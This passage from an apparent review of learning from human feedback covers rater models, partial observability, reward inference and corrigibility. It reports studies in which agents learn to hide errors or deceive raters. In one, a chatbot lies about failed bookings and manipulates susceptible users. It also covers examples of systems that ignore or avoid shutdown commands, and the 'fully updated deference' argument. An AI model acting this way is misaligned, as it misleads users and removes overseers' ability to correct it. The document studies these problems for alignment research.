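$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that raters judged an answer differently for reasons the data don't record.

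They tested the idea on a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
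|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, all data, ordinary score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, all data, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the value at the bottom 1% of an answer's range. The improvement came from this caution, since the distributional model's ordinary score did worse than the standard method. Caution wouldn't help the low-income students, though. Leaving out the grant is worth 0 to everyone, while including it has a worst case of −1, so a cautious chatbot would still leave it out.

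In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much average utility pooling can lose when each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each training method, they calculated the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method achieves. If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $\beta/2$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably users choose the option they prefer. With $\beta = 5$, the ratio is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only 40% of the possible average. The limit gets worse as users become more reliable, because a user who almost never makes a mistake reveals little about how strongly they prefer one option to the other.

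RLHF can do far worse than this limit. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, its worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Nash learning from human feedback roughly matches the limit. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any rival policy.

Extra assumptions can also help. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a method that recovers the population's average preferences if individual preferences are spread symmetrically. That assumption fails in the grant example, where a minority cares a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that a common approach gives each rater their own $\beta$, and that several recent methods fit separate reward models to individuals or groups. A separate positive $\beta$ can't represent two groups who prefer opposite answers,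 so the grant example needs separate reward models. Fitting these requires more information about the raters, because anonymous pairwise comparisons can't identify the different types of rater, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

The right way to combine raters' judgements also depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have authority of their own. A developer could reasonably treat disagreement as error in the first case, but in the third it is closer to a divided vote.

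### Raters without a stable preference

The Bradley-Terry formula treats a rater's errors as random, so they average out with enough data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a preference at all, because people will answer even when they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency biased the results. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Consistent raters aren't necessarily right, but this shows that the labels depend heavily on which raters are included.

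*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that a rater's state while rating may also shift their choices. Existing datasets usually lack direct measures of this state or of what the rater has already been exposed to, so the idea is hard to test on them.

Language models, which developers increasingly use as raters, don't fit the formula either. Suppose a rater prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Any model that gives each option a score and adds the same kind of independent noise, including Bradley-Terry, implies that the rater prefers A to C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition and found significant violations for every language model on every dataset, which no single ranking with random noise could explain.

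### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater who reads a poem sees the whole thing. A rater who judges an AI agent's work on a computer may see only a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees an observation $o$ and has a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about the sequence of events $s$ behind it. The rater compares observations by their expected value under that belief,

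$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

where $G(s)$ is the true value of what happened. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. Standard RLHF then rewards the agent for how good its work looks to the rater.

In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and can try to install a second program. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it down to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, which makes a failure worth −5 because the user dislikes having errors hidden. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and a rater who sees that log thinks both explanations are equally likely:

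| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries, and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

With these values, RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a log with no error message comes from a run that failed.

But suspicion causes a different problem. If only 10% of attempts succeed, the agent should stop, because trying is worth −2.5 on average. A rater who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values stopping at −4.4, so RLHF trains the agent to make a visible attempt. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification": the agent sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They call the opposite fault, making the rater overestimate the result, "deceptive inflation". They proved that if events fully determine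 what the rater sees, any suboptimal policy that RLHF settles on must show at least one of these faults.

Lang and colleagues tested whether the designer could correct for the rater's limited view, using four small simulations in which the machine knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, shown in the table, the agent trained with the corrected method still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. A reward function that puts a very high value on success with hidden errors therefore fits the feedback perfectly. When no such ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a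 small error in the inferred values.

Because nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a real task, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling beliefs about a limited set of features instead. Their model multiplies how strongly the rater believes each feature is present by how much they like it, then adds up the results to get the rater's score.

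For example, suppose a reviewer judges four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one contains a security hole. The reviewer believes that none of the four has a hole, so their scores give no evidence of how they feel about holes, and a machine could conclude that they like them. If the reviewer also judges a fifth piece and spots the hole in it, the machine can infer how much they dislike holes. Missing the earlier hole then does no harm, provided the machine knows that the reviewer missed it.

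Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to predict these beliefs. The AI model doesn't need to use the same concepts as the rater, as long as a weighted sum of its internal features can reproduce the rater's concepts and beliefs. They haven't tested this, and the AI model would have to predict what people overlook as well as what they see.

Newer experiments show the same problem in language-model agents. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), raters didn't see everything the agents did during role-play, online shopping and search tasks. Training for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100%. A training method that accounts for the rater's limited view brought it close to zero in all three tasks. In role-play, the resulting agent always confessed its errors, which earned it low scores from the reward model.

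### What a comparison expresses

When people compare two sequences of actions, they may judge the results or the decisions. Most RLHF research assumes that they add up the rewards within each sequence and apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each sequence falls short of the best possible decisions. When every action has a predictable result, the regret of a sequence $\sigma$ is

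$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that someone could still earn from state $s$.

Suppose a delivery van is ten steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and another shows it driving two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

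Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a delivery game with known rewards. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model, and the rewards it inferred led to better policies. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, while unlimited comparisons based on summed reward sometimes aren't. However, the regret model assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful when the task is beyond their expertise.

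*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the machine assumes they judge by summed reward. The machine then mistakes a measure of how good each decision was for the reward itself.

Instead of fitting the model to people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the model. They taught participants the game's rewards, then tried to change how participants used those rewards to compare paths. These are the results relative to control groups:

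| Method | Target model | People per group | Did choices fit the model better? | Did the machine learn better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's total or regret | Summed reward | 39–42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 42–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to use the model | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
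| | Regret | 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the figures isn't possible in practice because it requires already knowing the rewards. Rewording the question is the easiest method. For the regret model, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither reworded question significantly moved people towards its intended model, and one moved them towards the other model. The groups were small, and the researchers judged the last column of the table by comparing learning curves without a statistical test.

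Most language-model training compares single answers, for which the two models largely coincide. The distinction will matter more as developers train agents on long tasks. For example, if an agent skips a backup and happens to lose no data, a rater who judges outcomes will approve, but one who judges decisions won't.

### Feedback from the model's own users

Users' thumbs-up ratings are free, so developers have a reason to train on them directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this does to a chatbot. They repeatedly trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. The users asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice on risky choices, and opinions on politics.

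When all the users gave high ratings to harmful answers that pleased them, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one example, a booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

In the emotional-support conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users open to this kind of influence. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, but behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

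The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

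These results depend on how realistic the simulated users are, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes the behaviour worse.

The incentive closely resembles that of Taylor's two-model agent. The training process treats a high rating as evidence of a good answer, however the model obtained it, just as $Q$ treats "I like it" as evidence even after the drug. The model also learns by trial and error which answers different users rate highly, which is the role of $P$. Everitt and Hutter proved that their two-model agent ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does, which makes the connection more precise.

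But the mistaken inference is in the developer's training rule, and the chatbot need not hold any beliefs about what its users want or expect those beliefs to change. The parallel is also weaker for paid raters, because a model can't change comparisons they have already made. Its learning is riggable only if developers collect new feedback on its answers and train on that. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

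Real ratings show a similar bias. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of real conversations mentioned earlier, analysed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's model Claude and found that they rated conversations favourably even when these risked undermining their judgement or control. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show whether users would have preferred a different reply.

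*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes an attempt to train a widely used chatbot on such signals. Predicted thumbs-up ratings agreed well with the developers' ordinary reward model when used to compare versions of the chatbot, but they had several biases as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the signal rewarded flattery. Users also rarely rated clarifying questions, so the signal favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using these signals as a direct target and now uses them only to help rank candidate answers for training.

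## What an agent can do when its human model does not fit

A machine can become certain of a wrong utility function without any warning unless it checks how well its best candidate function predicts what the person does. If even that function predicts poorly, the machine can rely less on its model, ask the person, or let the person decide.

### Treating β as unknown

Designers usually fix the rationality parameter $\beta$ in advance. The machine can instead infer $\beta$ together with the utility function, using the same update described earlier for biases. Its estimate of $\beta$ then falls when no candidate utility function explains the human's behaviour.

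Suppose a person guides a robot arm that is carrying a cup of coffee. The robot considers two utility functions, one for keeping the cup low and one for keeping it away from a laptop:

| Path | Value if the person wants the cup low | Value if the person wants it away from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 |
| High, wide of the laptop | 0 | 1 |
| High, over the laptop | 0 | −1 |

In fact the person wants to keep the coffee off their clothes, so they take the path over the laptop. The robot starts with even odds on the two utility functions, and even odds on $\beta = 3$ and $\beta = 0$.

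1. With $\beta = 3$, this path has a probability of 0.045 if the person wants the cup low and 0.002 if they want it away from the laptop.
2. With $\beta = 0$, it has a probability of 1/3 in both cases.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $\beta = 3$ falls from 0.50 to 0.07, and the probability that the person wants the cup low rises only from 0.50 to 0.53.

A robot with $\beta$ fixed at 3 would have become 95% sure that the person wants the cup low, and it would have been just as sure if the person had taken the low path. The robot that infers $\beta$ reacts differently to the low path, raising the probability of $\beta = 3$ to 0.59 and the probability that the person wants the cup low to 0.77.

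### Robots that infer their own confidence

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this idea to help a small drone avoid a walking person. The drone's model assumed that the person was heading straight for a known place. The drone kept probabilities for about ten values of $\beta$ and updated them after each movement, giving less weight to older movements. When $\beta$ fell, the forecast covered a wider area where the person might go, and the drone left more room.

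The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the method with two drones whose $\beta$ was fixed, one very low and one high:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three drones did about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that inferred $\beta$ almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner. Both of the others came closer to the person.
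- When people walked to a goal that wasn't on the drone's list, all three kept similar distances, but the drone that inferred $\beta$ was several seconds faster.

Because the walks were recordings, nobody could react to the drone.

In those tests the robot only had to predict where people would go. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to learning what people want. Since only the product $\beta U$ affects behaviour, the paper fixed the overall size of the utility weights so that a low $\beta$ would indicate a poor fit and not just the scale of the utilities.

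Twelve people guided a robot arm that could represent three features: efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked them to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their bodies, a feature the robot could not represent, its confidence was low for every set of weights.

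The full calculation was too slow for a robot that has to respond to a push while it is moving. For pushes, the researchers estimated $\beta$ as

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

where $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the person's effort. Someone who pushes the arm straight down to lower the cup wastes no effort, so $\hat\beta$ is high. If they push mostly sideways and the cup drops slightly, $\hat\beta$ is low, and the robot mostly ignores the drop.

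In a further study, 12 people corrected the arm as it carried a cup. When the robot could represent the feature they were correcting, inferring $\beta$ made no significant difference. When it could not, inferring $\beta$ significantly reduced the error in the robot's final behaviour. Inferring $\beta$ also significantly changed participants' ratings of unwanted learning, but not their ratings of whether the robot understood them.

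### Why low confidence is not enough

The robot can tell from a low $\beta$ that something is wrong, but not what. $\beta$ can be low even when no feature is missing. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually, while the robot's model predicted that they would lower it immediately. A single demonstration therefore fitted poorly, although the model included the right feature. The robot identified that feature only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

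The opposite error is more dangerous. The researchers also asked people to start from a different position and keep the cup away from their bodies. Some of the natural paths from there also avoided the laptop, and from one such demonstration the robot wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common as robots consider more utility functions, because one of them will usually explain any single action.

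A steady bias has the same effect. In the peanut example, the shopper buys the flashy pack in 73% of weeks because they have never noticed the better one beside it. If the machine can infer any $\beta$ from zero upwards, the false utility function, on which the shopper prefers the flashy pack, fits best with $\beta$ at about 0.75, while the true one fits best with $\beta$ at 0, as if the shopper chose at random. The machine still converges on the false one, but each week multiplies the odds in its favour by only about 1.2 on average, compared with 2.1 when $\beta$ is fixed at 1. The daily smoker is a more extreme case, because their behaviour is so regular that the machine would infer a high $\beta$ and a strong preference for smoking.

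### Asking about the right thing

If an agent can identify roughly where its model of a person is weak, it can ask them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own $\beta$, representing how carefully the person attended to that feature while teaching. If someone's demonstrations move a cup past a laptop at very different distances, they may not care about the distance, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot can't distinguish these cases from the demonstrations alone, because either a zero utility weight or a zero $\beta$ removes the feature from the formula.

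The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. It uses simulations to judge how much variation is normal, and a language model to discard features that are probably irrelevant. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain how to handle, such as the distance to a laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives more weight to what they show about that feature and less to what they show about the others.

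In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the researchers compared this explanation with two alternatives. These are the average changes in reward after three more demonstrations, as a share of the range between the worst and best test paths:

| What the robot did before the new demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Only asked for them | −0.018 |
| Showed what it would currently do | −0.016 |
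| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The gain is small and depends on how the robot weights the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the change after an explanation was −0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But the robot can justify that weighting only if it knows what the person was attending to, and the explanation gives it a reason to assume this. Participants who only saw the robot's behaviour often misjudged which feature was the problem.

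Comparisons take less physical effort than demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues had the robot show two paths and ask which the person preferred. It chose the pair with the largest expected information gain,

$$I(w; q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\left[H(w \mid q)\right]$$

where $w$ is the set of utility weights, $q$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy, here in bits. Suppose the robot gives even odds to whether the person minds the cup passing close to them. If their answer is 80% reliable, a question about this is worth 0.28 bits. A question that they would answer in the same way under either hypothesis is worth nothing.

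The reshaped prior described earlier makes the robot most uncertain about the badly taught features, so this rule selects questions about them. In simulation, the largest gain over the standard method was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the person had taught two features badly. In the user study, the prior and a sentence naming the badly taught feature each improved the learned reward, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The sentence also made questions easier to answer, though participants didn't significantly prefer having it. In some simulations, the benefit of these focused questions faded as more were asked, because the robot learned nothing from the answers about how to weigh the named feature against the others.

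In both user studies, the experimenters supplied the badly taught feature, and both methods cover only features on the robot's list.

Asking the person can fix mistakes that observation can't, because the question determines which options they consider. If the machine shows the peanut shopper both packs, they will pick the plain one 73% of the time. Each answer for the plain pack divides the odds in favour of the flashy pack by 2.7, so seven more answers for the plain pack than for the flashy one would cancel the evidence from the first ten weeks. But answers are also behaviour, so the machine still needs a rationality model to interpret them.

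### When a robot should obey

The third option is for the machine to obey the person even when its own estimate favours something else. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in each round, uses it as evidence about the person's utilities, and then obeys or takes another action. They proved that if the robot's model is right and it maximises expected utility under its posterior, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. If the person makes mistakes, it does better, and in the long run it obeys only the orders that are best for the person.

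The researchers then gave simulated robots the wrong list of features:

| The robot's list | Obedience compared with the right list | Reward compared with always obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Some features missing | Lower | Sometimes worse |
| Some irrelevant features added | Higher | Better |

An order can look like a mistake to the robot if the order serves a feature missing from the robot's list of features. Extra features make this less likely because they give the robot more ways to explain an order, and with enough data it learns that the irrelevant ones have no weight. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

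Their analysis also provides a test for missing features. For example, a robot whose only feature is departure time can't easily explain the midday traveller's order, because no weight favours midday. The researchers' robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. If it often wouldn't have, it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

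Bobu and colleagues suggest the opposite as one use for low confidence. They say that an assistive robot may sometimes dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. Neither this robot nor an obedient one would learn much from the correction, but only the obedient one would move the cup away from the person's clothes.

Even a robot with an accurate model may learn too little from a correction. In the park example, seeing one person on the pavement raised the probability that the grass is off limits only to 2/3, because people who don't mind the grass use the pavement too. A robot that crosses the grass unless it is 80% sure that this is unacceptable would still cross. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that the probability has such a ceiling whenever every action that is best under the true goal is also best under another. To fix this, the paper proposes that people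 choose actions that teach, and that the robot interpret them that way. This carries the risk that Milli and Dragan found in assuming that people are teaching.

### When a wrong model removes the reason to obey

Some researchers hope that uncertainty about what people want will make machines accept correction without a special rule. In the rug example, crossing straight away is worth 0.1 on average under the robot's prior. Waiting to see whether the person presses the off switch is worth 0.44, because the person will usually stop the robot if they care about the rug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved similar results for the off-switch game in 2017.

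*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed how a programming error can destroy this incentive. In its example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the system's reward function turns the −50 into 54, and the system doesn't know this error is possible. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person says, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The harm lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the person can gain in any other case.

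Carey then tried several ways of adding a shutdown command:

| Design | What the faulty system does |
|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey | Ignores the command |
| The programmers force it to obey | Shuts down |
| They force it to obey, but it can avoid the state where the command works | Avoids that state |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a system with no error, so neither is useful |
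| As above, with a reward equal to what it expected from continuing | Avoids the state if doing so brings even a tiny benefit |

Carey also found a case in which Milli and colleagues' test fails. Suppose the system's model of the world treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the system always performs the bad one. Its predictions of the person's orders would look perfect, so it would pass the test and then do the wrong thing indefinitely. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. He considers this feasible within assistance games but doesn't give a design.

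### Fully updated deference

Carey's examples involve errors, but a machine also has less reason to defer as it learns. In the rug example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the probability that the person cares falls below about 13%. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this a general objection to relying on uncertainty. We might want an AI to accept shutdown because we know more than it does about what its goal should be, but it can do better by learning that goal from observing us and then pursuing it without us.

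Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The post gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to accept correction about the paperclips.

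One reply from defenders of assistance games is that losing deference is harmless if the machine has learned the right values, so the real problem is learning them correctly. This is true, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the learning has gone wrong, and a machine that is confident in the wrong values also stops deferring.

A second reply is that a machine with a sensible prior would never become certain, because behaviour can't fully separate values from mistakes. But the machine could stay uncertain and still gain nothing by deferring, because deferring is worthwhile only if the machine can learn from the person's decision. Planner-reward pairs that predict the same behaviour also predict the same use of the off switch, so a press isn't evidence for one pair over another.

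The most practical reply is that temporary deference gives people time to find errors, though how much time depends on the rationality model. In the rug example, one uninterrupted crossing lowers the probability to below 13%, so the robot stops waiting, even if the person was in another room and couldn't have pressed the switch.

### What each response requires

| Response | What has to be true |
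|---|---|
| Lowering confidence | The error makes the person's behaviour surprising, and a cautious action is available |
| Asking | The machine can express the missing point in a question, and interprets the answer correctly |
| Deferring | The person judges better than the machine and notices the problem in time, and the machine obeys even when its model advises against it |

The peanut shopper's behaviour isn't surprising enough to trigger the first response. A machine that obeys the shopper will keep buying the flashy pack, but a simple question can reveal the mistake. Asking the person protecting their clothes about listed features doesn't help, but obeying their push does. A smoker who asks for cigarettes and also says they want to quit gives two conflicting instructions, so the designer has to decide which one the machine should follow.
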